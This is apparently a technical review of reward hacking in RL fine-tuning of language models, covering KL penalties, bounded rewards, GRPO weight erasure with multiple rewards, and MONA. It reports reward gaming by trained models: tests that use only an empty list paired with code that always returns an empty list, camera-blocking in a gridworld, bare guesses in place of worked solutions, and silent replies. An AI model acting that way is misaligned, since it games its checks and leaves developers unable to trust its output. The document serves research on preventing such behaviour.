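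ρE(π) − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E(π)²).

Here E(π)² is the part of the policy's shift that pursuing E accounts for. The worst-case reward can punish only the rest.

On the chatbot task, Liu and colleagues' method had a worst-case score of −0.10, compared with −1.84 for the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Its true reward was slightly lower, at 16.32 against 16.51, while the reference model scored 15.97. On the traffic task, the worst-case score improved from about −19,600 to −268, and the true reward was again somewhat lower. These worst-case scores leave out runs that reached situations the reference policy never visited, where the correlation puts no limit on how bad the reward could be. The method also needs a value for ρ, and Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate one when nothing better is known.

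### Bounded rewards

Another approach is to limit the reward instead of strengthening the penalty. If the rewards of any two responses differ by at most R, the closed form implies that no response can become more than e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the one-in-a-billion response can reach a probability of at most about two in 100,000.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bounded reward called Preference as Reward (PAR). The reward model scores the policy's response and a response to the same prompt from the reference model. The policy's reward is the predicted probability that people would prefer its response, computed from the gap between the two scores with the formula given earlier for reward models. A lead of five points gives a reward of 0.993, so raising the lead to 10,000 points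 adds only 0.007.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its responses with the reference model's. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark were as follows.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
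| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping failed, which shows that an upper limit isn't enough by itself. It probably failed because the limits depended on the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, so they could rise as the policy found higher-scoring exploits. PAR's scale doesn't move because it compares each response with a fixed reference model.

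On another dataset, PAR also prevented a collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse even with the original score, and PAR helped it less. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic (a second network that learns to predict future reward). This supports Fu and colleagues' view that much of the benefit comes from stabilizing the critic's predictions. PAR barely improved a run's best checkpoint, but it kept the policy good for longer, so the choice of when to stop mattered less.

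The theoretical limit probably explains little of this success. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 in the main comparison, where e^(R/β) is e²⁰⁰, far too large to restrict anything in practice. Such a limit also doesn't prevent ordinary exploits. If a flattering answer gets a reward of 0.9, an honest one gets 0.6 and the reference model flatters 1% of the time, the best policy flatters about 17% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01.

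A cap can also distort a reward that should be extreme. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if all losses beyond some point counted the same. They add that the limit has to apply to each response, not only to the average, because with heavy tails a policy can reach the highest useful average through rare exploits and otherwise stay close to the reference model.

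Ono and colleagues leave the reward unbounded and weaken the updates that depend on unreliable scores. Their method measures how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response's score across its group's average. If a small change would be enough, the response has less influence on training. In tests on summarization and instruction following, the method had higher win rates than existing methods in most settings.

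### When the reference model is not safe

These penalties all measure distance from the reference model, so they protect good behavior only if that model behaves well. If it guesses on half of all problems, the policy can guess just as often without penalty. The harder case is a reference model that nearly always behaves well but gives some probability to behavior its designers would never accept.

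In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study reference models that imitate people. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL of people's behavior from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so by the usual standard the imitation is excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from it and receives no penalty, but its KL from people's behavior is infinite.

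Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is hard to avoid in new situations. A careful imitator must give some probability to people starting to do something simple and unusual after an event it has never seen. Their proof uses an idealized imitator that assigns probability to every computable pattern of behavior, giving more weight to those with short descriptions. For each pattern, there is another that is identical until the new event and then switches to reward-seeking behavior. If describing this switch takes 20 extra bits, the second pattern has at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. Making the switch then adds at most about 14 nats to a policy's penalty, however long it acts afterwards.

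More training data helps very little. The remaining new events become more complicated to describe, but the complexity of the simplest one grows extremely slowly.

They looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, using the base model as the reference. The policy played a teacher, the base model played a student, and the policy earned reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation was limited to 256 tokens and had a total KL budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once both had been silent for a while, the base model also predicted more silence.

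With a budget of 10 nats, the policy showed the same behavior but was less successful. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues argue that the policy had moved further from real conversations than from the base model, because probably fewer than one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real teachers would behave this way. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget didn't make the silence less frequent. A low KL per token can therefore be misleading, so they advise developers to look at the total KL.

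In the experiment, the policy used a modest KL budget to reach behavior that the people who produced the training data would hardly ever have shown. This doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and silence was a simple behavior for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of human behavior gives it. With the leftover probability, it asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so staying close to the imitator guarantees staying at least as close to people. The researchers had no practical way to build such an imitator for language models, and they note that keeping a system this close to human behavior could also limit how far it can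 surpass human performance.

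## How training lets the easier reward take over

The exchange bound limits how much T a model can lose if training gets close to the highest weighted sum. GRPO, a common method for training language models, can end up far from that maximum because it rescales the rewards before using them. The rescaling can change the weights a developer chose, and sometimes cancels them.

### How GRPO scores a response

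GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the model writes a group of n responses, and each response i receives a total reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/s,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the push is stronger when the advantage is larger. A clipping rule limits how far the probabilities can move before the model writes new responses. The group's average takes the place of the critic in PPO.

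Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the model.

When a group of n responses contains only two reward levels and K responses reach the higher one, those K responses each have an advantage of √((n − K)/K), and the others each have −√(K/(n − K)). Neither advantage depends on the distance between the two levels.

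### How a weight disappears

This is harmless with one reward, but Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show that it can cancel the weight on a second one. Suppose a developer rewards correctness and brevity, and the model writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, one of them short. If brevity has a weight of 0.5, the short answer earns 0.5 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.5/8 and the standard deviation is 0.5 × √7/8, so the short answer's advantage is

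(0.5 × 7/8)/(0.5 × √7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

If brevity has a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.5, the weight cancels in the same way, so the advantage is still 2.65.

The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. Suppose one answer is correct but long, one is short but wrong, and six are neither correct nor short. With equal weights, the first two each have an advantage of 1.73. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.63 and the short one has −0.08, so training slightly discourages the short answer.

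Groups without a correct answer are common on hard problems. If a model solves each problem 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. Those groups would have no effect if training rewarded only correctness, but adding even a tiny brevity reward makes them push the model toward short answers at full strength.

### How variance sets the effective weights

The same distortion happens less completely in groups where both rewards vary. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out the weights that GRPO effectively applies when it adds the rewards before normalizing them. Let σ_T, σ_E and σ_S be the standard deviations of T, E and their weighted sum within a group, and let Z_T and Z_E be the two rewards after each is standardized on its own. Then

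A = (wσ_T/σ_S) Z_T + ((1 − w)σ_E/σ_S) Z_E.

A reward that varies more within the group therefore has a larger effective weight. Suppose w is 0.9, T has a standard deviation of 0.1, E has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The effective weights are then 0.41 for T and 0.91 for E, although the developer gave T nine times the weight of E. When T doesn't vary at all, as with the eight wrong answers, σ_S equals (1 − w)σ_E and the effective weight of E is exactly 1.

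Girgis and colleagues demonstrated this in a small gridworld, where an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal. Lava covers a fifth of the tiles, and the agent is penalized for stepping on it, with a penalty weight that they varied from 0 to 1. When they summed the rewards before normalizing, even the smallest positive weight, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. This is probably because an untrained agent seldom reaches the goal, so the runs in a group differ mostly in how much lava they touch. When they normalized the rewards separately, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. The lava penalty is a safety term rather than an exploitable reward, so summing first happened to strengthen the term a developer would want to protect.

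Girgis and colleagues trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes, with 80% of the reward weight on staying within the drivable area. Another 15% went to avoiding collisions and driving in the right direction, and only 5% to other goals, including progress along the route. Before reinforcement learning, the model stayed within the drivable area in 78.9% of real test scenes. After training on the summed rewards, this fell to 64.3%, while the progress score rose from 0.84 to 0.97. With the same weights but each reward normalized separately, the model stayed within the area in 76.5% of scenes, still slightly below the rate before training.

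### Normalizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO, or multi-objective GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group and then adds up the results. GDPO does the same and then normalizes the totals again across the whole batch of prompts. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, explain that GDPO's designers wanted to prevent different combinations of rewards from collapsing into the same advantage. Under an equal sum, for instance, a correct long answer and a wrong short one both earn 0.5. (GDPO also offers conditional rewards, which are a kind of gate.)

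Normalizing each reward separately distinguishes these two answers, but it favors whichever success is rarer in the group. We can see this by comparing two groups of eight answers with equal reward weights.

| Group | Response | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct and long, 5 wrong and short, 2 wrong and long | Correct and long | 0.58 | 1.35 |
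| | Wrong and short | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 6 correct and long, 1 wrong and short, 1 wrong and long | Correct and long | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| | Wrong and short | 0.38 | 0.91 |

In the first group, correct answers are rare, and separate normalization helps them. In the second, the model already solves most problems, and the only short answer gets more than four times the advantage of a correct one.

Separate normalization preserves small weights if the developer applies them after standardizing. With a weight of 0.001, the only short answer among eight wrong answers has an advantage of about 0.0026 instead of 2.65. Separate normalization also magnifies noise. In an example from He and colleagues, one reward is almost at its maximum and differs between responses by only 0.05. Standardizing turns those differences into advantages of about 1.41, enough to reverse the ranking produced by the other, more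 informative reward.

### A model with two rewards

Li and colleagues study where training leads in the long run by analyzing a single prompt with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward corresponds to T and the auxiliary one to E. The model has three options, which we can think of as doing nothing useful, guessing briefly and working the problem out. Let b be the chance that a response earns both rewards, and let ρ be the chance that working succeeds when it doesn't earn both.

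| Option | Both rewards | T only | E only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess | b | 0 | 1 − b | 0 |
| Work | b | (1 − b)ρ | 0 | (1 − b)(1 − ρ) |

Guessing always earns E, but trying to solve the problem can fail to earn T. This is usual in practice, since anyone can write a short answer but solving the problem takes skill.

The theorem covers every symmetric rule for combining the rewards, meaning a rule that gives the same total if T and E trade places. The rule must also give a higher total for one success than for none, and never a lower total for two than for one. If b and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of guessing to 1 from any starting policy that gives each option some probability, even one that nearly always works the problem out.

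The proof compares guessing and working under the same luck. With probability b, both options earn both rewards and are equally good. Otherwise guessing earns one reward for certain, while working earns one only with probability ρ. Guessing therefore never does worse, and its average lead is

(1 − b)(1 − ρ) × (pay for one success − pay for none).

If the other responses in a group stay the same, raising one response's reward never lowers its advantage. Under any policy, guessing therefore has a higher average advantage than working, and working has a higher one than doing nothing useful. Training first eliminates the useless option, then replaces working with guessing.

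Working can still become more common for a while, because the model learns faster about options it tries often. Li and colleagues calculated one case with b = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, starting from a policy that gave 50% useless responses, 5% guesses and 45% work. The true value, which they assumed to be 0.9T + 0.1E, rose at first as work replaced useless responses, so a developer who checked only the early part of the run would have seen steady improvement. It then fell toward 0.19, although a policy that always worked would have scored 0.83. Guessing took 10,235 updates to reach 99% of responses.

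Guessing has the higher expected total under any symmetric rule, which makes the theorem less surprising. Following the exact gradient of the expected reward also leads to guessing, as does Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In these cases, training correctly maximizes a badly chosen sum of rewards. The theorem also shows that a good starting policy offers no lasting protection. The proof doesn't cover MO-GRPO. In calculations from the same starting policy, MO-GRPO also ended up guessing at b = 0.1, but it kept working at b = 0.2.

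Whether guessing is a bad outcome depends on what the developer values. If only T matters, guessing is worse whenever ρ is above zero. If a correct answer is worth three times as much as a short one, guessing is worse only when ρ is above 1/3.

### Which weights are safe

A developer who trusts T more would give it a larger weight, and the theorem doesn't apply to unequal weights. Li and colleagues calculated what happens in that case for groups of eight when no response can earn both rewards. The table gives the largest ratio of E's weight to T's at which the model learns to work instead of guessing.

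| Success rate ρ | Exact gradient or Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting at 85% work and 5% guessing | GRPO, starting at 10% work and 60% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A 1 means that any weight on E below T's is safe. A 0 means that guessing won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001. Weights of 0.9 on T and 0.1 on E give a ratio of 0.11, which is safe everywhere in the table except the bottom right corner.

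The second column is what the weighted sum itself implies, because working earns ρ times T's weight on average. At low success rates GRPO is less forgiving than that. To see why, take weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a success rate of 0.3, so that working earns 0.27 on average and guessing earns 0.1. Suppose a group contains seven guesses and one worked answer. If the worked answer is correct, it earns 0.9 and has an advantage of 2.65. If it is wrong, it earns 0 while all the guesses earn 0.1, and its advantage is −2.65. On average its advantage is

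0.3 × 2.65 − 0.7 × 2.65 = −1.06.

GRPO therefore discourages working here, although working earns 2.7 times as much as guessing. In such a group, GRPO encourages a worked answer only if it succeeds more than half the time, regardless of the weights. Dr.GRPO would give a worked answer here an average advantage of about +0.15.

At high success rates the same effect protects T. In a group of seven correct worked answers and one guess, the guess has an advantage of −2.65 even if E's weight is only slightly below T's. This is why every ratio below 1 is safe under GRPO at ρ = 0.9, while only ratios below 0.9 are safe under the sum itself.

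When ρ was 0.2 or less, guessing took over at every ratio tested, even from the starting policy whose responses were mostly work. Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for a set of prompts that includes very hard ones. That goes slightly beyond the calculation, which assumes the model learns each prompt separately. A language model that learns to work on easier problems may also work on hard ones, but a habit of guessing can spread too. Guessing is also easier to prevent if some responses can earn both rewards. With b = 0.1 and a start of 50% useless responses, 5% guesses and 45% work, weighting T about four times as heavily as E was enough to keep guessing from taking over at ρ = 0.3.

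### Experiments on mathematics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, without a KL penalty in the main comparison. Correctness was the primary reward. They tested two auxiliary rewards, each paired with correctness in separate runs:

- Brevity paid 1 for any response under 200 tokens. Short correct solutions exist, so a response can earn both rewards.
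- The negative-answer reward paid 1 if the final answer was below zero, imitating a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

The table shows the share of 1,498 new problems for which at least one of four sampled answers was correct (pass@4). All runs used GRPO unless the table names another method.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
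|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Equal sum, Dr.GRPO | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| Equal weights, MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Lagrangian version | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |

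After training on the equal sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, the 4B model wrote bare answers with no working. Its responses averaged 9 tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone. A single answer was correct 20.7% of the time, and sampling four answers hardly helped. In the negative-answer task, training on the equal sum led both models to give a negative answer almost every time.

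The weighted sum can't explain why the run with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed. On the 4B model with brevity, that run ended with 20.0% of single answers correct and every response short, for a sum of 0.9 × 0.200 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. Training on correctness alone had produced 50.3% correct and 19.9% short, which comes to 0.47 under the same weights. The model lost 0.303 of T and gained 0.801 of E, but the exchange bound allows a loss of only 0.089 for that gain. The other 0.214 arose because training ended at a policy with a much lower sum than one the same model had reached in another run. With equal weights, by contrast, the short guesses had the higher sum, at 0.60 against 0.35.

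Weight erasure is a plausible cause, since the original 4B model solved only about 5% of the problems and most groups would have had no correct answer. But Li and colleagues didn't isolate this cause, because they ran Dr.GRPO and MO-GRPO only with equal weights. Their results don't show whether a weight of 0.9 on correctness would have worked under either method.

The same weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did protect the 4B model in the negative-answer task. Its pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached when trained on correctness alone, and only 4.1% of its answers were negative. They failed on the 1.7B model, where weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative-answer reward all led to nearly 100% negative answers, and lower weights only delayed this result.

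The 4B and 1.7B models may have behaved differently because of their success rates, since a higher success rate makes a moderate weight safer in the two-reward model. After training on correctness alone, the 4B model got 50% of single answers right and the 1.7B model got 31%. This explanation fits only loosely, because the 4B model was slightly less accurate at the start and the same weights failed on it in the brevity task. However, giving up careful work reduced accuracy less in the brevity task, because a short guess was right about a fifth of the time, while a negative answer was almost always wrong.

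A KL penalty didn't solve the problem. At β = 0.01, the equal sum with brevity still left the 4B model with 20.3% of single answers correct. At β = 1, the model didn't collapse, but it barely learned anything and got 5.4% right.

### Programs and other models

The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues trained the models to write programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests. One auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The other was for finishing in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, so only programs that exit almost immediately could get it. The table gives pass@4 on 185 new problems.

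| Training | 1.7B, under 60 ms | 1.7B, under 3 ms | 4B, under 60 ms | 4B, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness alone | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Equal weights, MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.016 | 0.372 | 0.123 |

The 4B model lost less than half of its score with the 60-millisecond reward, but most of it with the 3-millisecond one.

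The easier reward took longer to take over in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When trained on an equal sum of correctness and the negative-answer reward, the model performed as well as it did when trained on correctness alone for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% correct. When the second reward was brevity, defined for this model as fewer than 512 tokens, it dropped to very short answers early on, recovered and kept fluctuating. It finished at 57.9% correct, compared with 70.8% when trained on correctness alone.

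Some runs avoided a full collapse. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on an equally weighted sum of the rewards with a limit of 128 tokens, learned to reason within the limit and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%, compared with 76.6% when trained on correctness alone. Fixed weights also kept accuracy high in Lu, Wang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B.

The auxiliary rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments were all synthetic and made exploits unusually easy. No developer would deliberately reward negative answers, and the brevity reward, unlike one that peaks at a target length, gave the full amount for a nine-token guess. The experiments show that a collapse can happen quickly and in several kinds of task, but not how often it happens with the rewards developers actually use. Li and colleagues' remedy is a gate that gives the auxiliary reward only for correct answers. They also tested a minimum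 rule, which gives the lower of the two rewards.

### Why the Lagrangian version failed

The Lagrangian runs had no floor on correctness, so they don't show that a floor can't protect it. Li and colleagues adapted an earlier method so that the multiplier kept the auxiliary reward at or above 0.5. The training reward was correctness plus the multiplier times the auxiliary reward, with a starting multiplier of 0.5. Once more than half of the responses earned the auxiliary reward, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone.

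Correctness still didn't recover. By then the model had probably almost stopped writing worked solutions, so GRPO had few successes to reinforce. Weight erasure may also have contributed, because in any group without a correct answer, the exploitable reward keeps its full effect until its multiplier reaches exactly zero. Dropping an exploitable reward after the model has learned the exploit may therefore be too late.

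Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems, with short responses as the main goal. The constraints were a minimum level of correctness and two format requirements.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Average tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constraints, rewards summed first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constraints, rewards normalized separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |

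The floors helped most when the rewards were normalized separately. If GRPO sums the rewards first, changing one multiplier also changes the standard deviation that divides all the rewards, so raising the multiplier on correctness doesn't reliably give correctness more influence. In the driving experiment, the multiplier for staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum under summed rewards, but the model still missed its target. The 7B model in the last row used twice as many tokens as the one trained with GDPO, so it was more accurate partly because it sacrificed less accuracy for brevity.

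### Cross-objective interference

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied the problem with less artificial rewards. They trained three small Qwen models on mathematics for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared seven existing ways of combining the rewards, including fixed weights, a Lagrangian method and methods that combine a separate gradient for each reward. All seven showed cross-objective interference on some models, in which some objectives improved while others got worse. With fixed weights, for example, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B quickly lost accuracy. On the base version, the Lagrangian method favored accuracy but neglected the other objectives. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, however, could improve on all three objectives under the same training procedures.

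The effect appeared with REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm, as well as with GRPO. Lu and Jiang explain it with a covariance law. If training takes a small step of size δ toward a higher total reward S, T changes by approximately

δ × Cov(T, S),

where the covariance is taken over the model's current responses to each prompt and averaged over prompts. T improves if responses with a high total also tend to have a high T. For a weighted sum,

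Cov(T, S) = w Var(T) + (1 − w) Cov(T, E).

Suppose a model follows the long worked policy from the first example half the time (T = 0.9, E = 0.2) and guesses in one word otherwise (T = 0.3, E = 1). Using these averages, the variance of T is 0.09 and the covariance of T and E is −0.12. Their weighted sum is w × 0.09 + (1 − w) × (−0.12). At w = 0.5 the sum is −0.015, so accuracy falls. At w = 0.6 it is +0.006, so accuracy rises.

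The covariance depends on the model's current behavior, so its sign can change during training. Accuracy may improve early and decline later even if the reward weights stay the same. The law describes only one small step, so a positive covariance now doesn't guarantee that T will be higher at the end of training.

Lu and Jiang used the law to design a method that measures each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises the objective's weight when the covariance falls below a target. They set the target at 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 each for conciseness and clarity, and the weight on accuracy grew much faster than the others. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method reached the highest accuracy of the methods tested and did well on conciseness and clarity. On the other two models, its final accuracy was slightly below the Lagrangian method's, but its responses were shorter and clearer.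 Someone still has to choose the targets, and higher weights can't help on prompts where every answer is wrong, because T doesn't vary there.

### What adaptive weighting achieves

Other adaptive methods increase the weight of whichever reward the model has learned least. He and colleagues weight each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). On a tool-calling benchmark with two model sizes, this raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points over the same algorithms with fixed weights. In these runs the model learned correctness before format, so the easier reward isn't always the auxiliary one.

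*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the weight on each reward by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how far that reward's average has risen within its possible range and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If s is 0.2 for correctness and 0.95 for format, then γ = 1 multiplies the ratio of the correctness weight to the format weight by 16. The method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee the model keeps what it learned earlier.

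These gains came from tasks where both rewards were worth improving. If one reward is exploitable, the same rules can make behavior worse. Suppose 90% of responses are correct and 10% earn E through an exploit. The coefficient of variation is then 0.33 for T and 3 for E, so He and colleagues' rule gives E nine times the weight of T. With equal starting weights and γ = 1, Wang and colleagues' rule gives the same ratio, because T has 0.1 of its range left and E has 0.9. Both rules measure how much a reward could still rise, without accounting for whether a developer would want it to.

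*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer name correctness as the priority. It calculates a separate gradient for each reward, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that reward fastest. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the part of the secondary gradient that opposes correctness. Suppose the gradient for T is (1, 0) and the one for E is (−2, 1). Adding them gives (−1, 1), which lowers T. Removing the opposing part changes the second gradient to (0, 1), and the sum becomes (1, 1), which raises T as fast as the gradient for T alone would. This holds only for a small step in that direction, and the optimizer can still change the direction when it applies the update.

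Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Their method reached an average accuracy of 66.7% on five benchmarks, the highest of the methods compared, and its responses were shorter than the original model's. But they also compared lengths only among correct answers, so a wrong answer earned no extra reward for being short. That alone removes the main incentive to guess, so it is unclear how much the protected gradient added.

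## Step-by-step approval combined with a reward for the outcome

Many agents work in several steps, for example by writing tests for a program and then writing the program. A developer can have an overseer (a person or another model) approve each step as it happens, and then add a reward for the outcome. If the overseer judges well, the approval is T and the outcome reward is E. The two rewards now arrive at different times, which gives the agent another way to gain reward from an exploit.

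### How later rewards reach earlier steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to everything the agent earns from that point on. For the first step, this is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. This is how an agent learns to plan, since a step that earns nothing now can still be worth taking for what it makes possible. But it also means that approval of the first step is only one term in the total.

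Suppose an agent writes tests and then earns a reward for the share that its code passes. With equal weights and no discounting, the totals could look like this.

| First step | Approval | Later reward for the code | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Skimpy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The overseer prefers the thorough tests, but training favors the skimpy ones because they make the second step easier. A weight on approval above 2/3 would reverse this. If the agent then writes ten programs against the same tests, the later gain grows from 0.4 to 4, and the weight has to exceed 0.95. If the overseer can't tell the two sets of tests apart and gives both 1.0, no weight below 1 makes training favor the thorough tests.

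In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an undesired strategy that gets a high return only by combining at least two necessary steps, none of which is enough alone. In the example, skimpy tests earn nothing extra until the agent writes code that exploits them.

### Removing later rewards from the choice

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each situation s, training looks for the action a with the highest

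r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The rewards for later steps don't appear. To implement this, the training program splits each finished run into one-step runs, gives each its own reward and approval, and then updates the model as usual.

An agent trained this way can still follow long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. If the overseer thinks thorough tests will help later, the agent earns approval for writing them. It earns nothing extra for a step whose benefits the overseer can't see.

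In the example, the first step now scores 1.0 for thorough tests and 0.8 for skimpy ones, whatever reward the code receives later. The outcome reward still trains the model to write code that passes the tests in the second step, but it doesn't affect which tests the model learns to write.

MONA differs from giving the outcome a small weight. With a weighted sum, the first step still receives (1 − w) times the reward it makes possible later, so a large enough exploit can outweigh any loss of approval. MONA multiplies that later reward by zero, so the developer doesn't need to know how large it could become. But MONA still adds the immediate reward to the approval, so the exchange bound still applies within each step.

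Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to control everything on a path from an action to a reward that counts toward its objective.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first action a₁ has paths of the form

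a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → … → s_j → r_j,

where s₁ is the situation that the action produces. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later situation and every later reward. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for a₁ are its own immediate reward and approval. The paths stop there, and the agent has an incentive to control only s₁ and those two rewards.

The approval itself can still be exploited, because an agent could earn more by making a bad step look promising to the overseer. But the agent no longer has a reason to prepare an exploit that would raise its reward several steps later.

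The theorem describes what training rewards, which doesn't fully determine what the agent will do. A step that earns high approval for ordinary reasons may happen to set up an exploit, which the agent may then find. Another part of training may also have given the agent a tendency to exploit rewards. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental discoveries much less dangerous than a deliberate search, but they don't claim that MONA rules them out.

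### Writing tests and then code

The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash and short Python problems. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote the code. Its reward for this step was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus small penalties for long code.

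Both versions of the experiment used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the choice of tests. Each version ran with ten random seeds, and the researchers measured true performance with high-quality tests that were not used in training.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the measured reward became high while the held-out test score stayed low. In one problem, the program had to remove consecutive duplicates from a list. The model wrote tests that all used an empty list, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

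Giving the test-writing score more weight would not have fixed this. Tests that use only an empty list are valid and correct, so the model lost little or no approval by writing them. MONA doesn't penalize such tests either, but it stops rewarding them for making the next step easy, and presumably the model then keeps more of its existing habit of writing varied tests. The approval was useful here even though it didn't measure test coverage, which the exploit reduced.

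The models tried multi-step exploits under both methods, so MONA didn't succeed merely because the exploit never came up. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at problems like these, so the researchers left room for improvement by prompting it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried and learned, so the size of MONA's effect may not carry over to ordinary coding.

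### Blocking the camera

The Camera Dropbox task lets the researchers study longer plans. An agent moves on a small grid, usually 4 × 4, with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, and the designers want the agent to push in just one. The exploit is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, which earns nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1.

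For the approval, the researchers defined a corrected reward that gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. They calculated the best policy for this reward and based the approval on how much that policy would go on to earn from each situation. They could then add random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight.

They also varied the optimization horizon, meaning how many steps of reward count toward each choice. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon as long as the whole run is ordinary reinforcement learning. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent learned to push in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera, because the points for the second box then counted toward the decision to move the first box in front of the lens.

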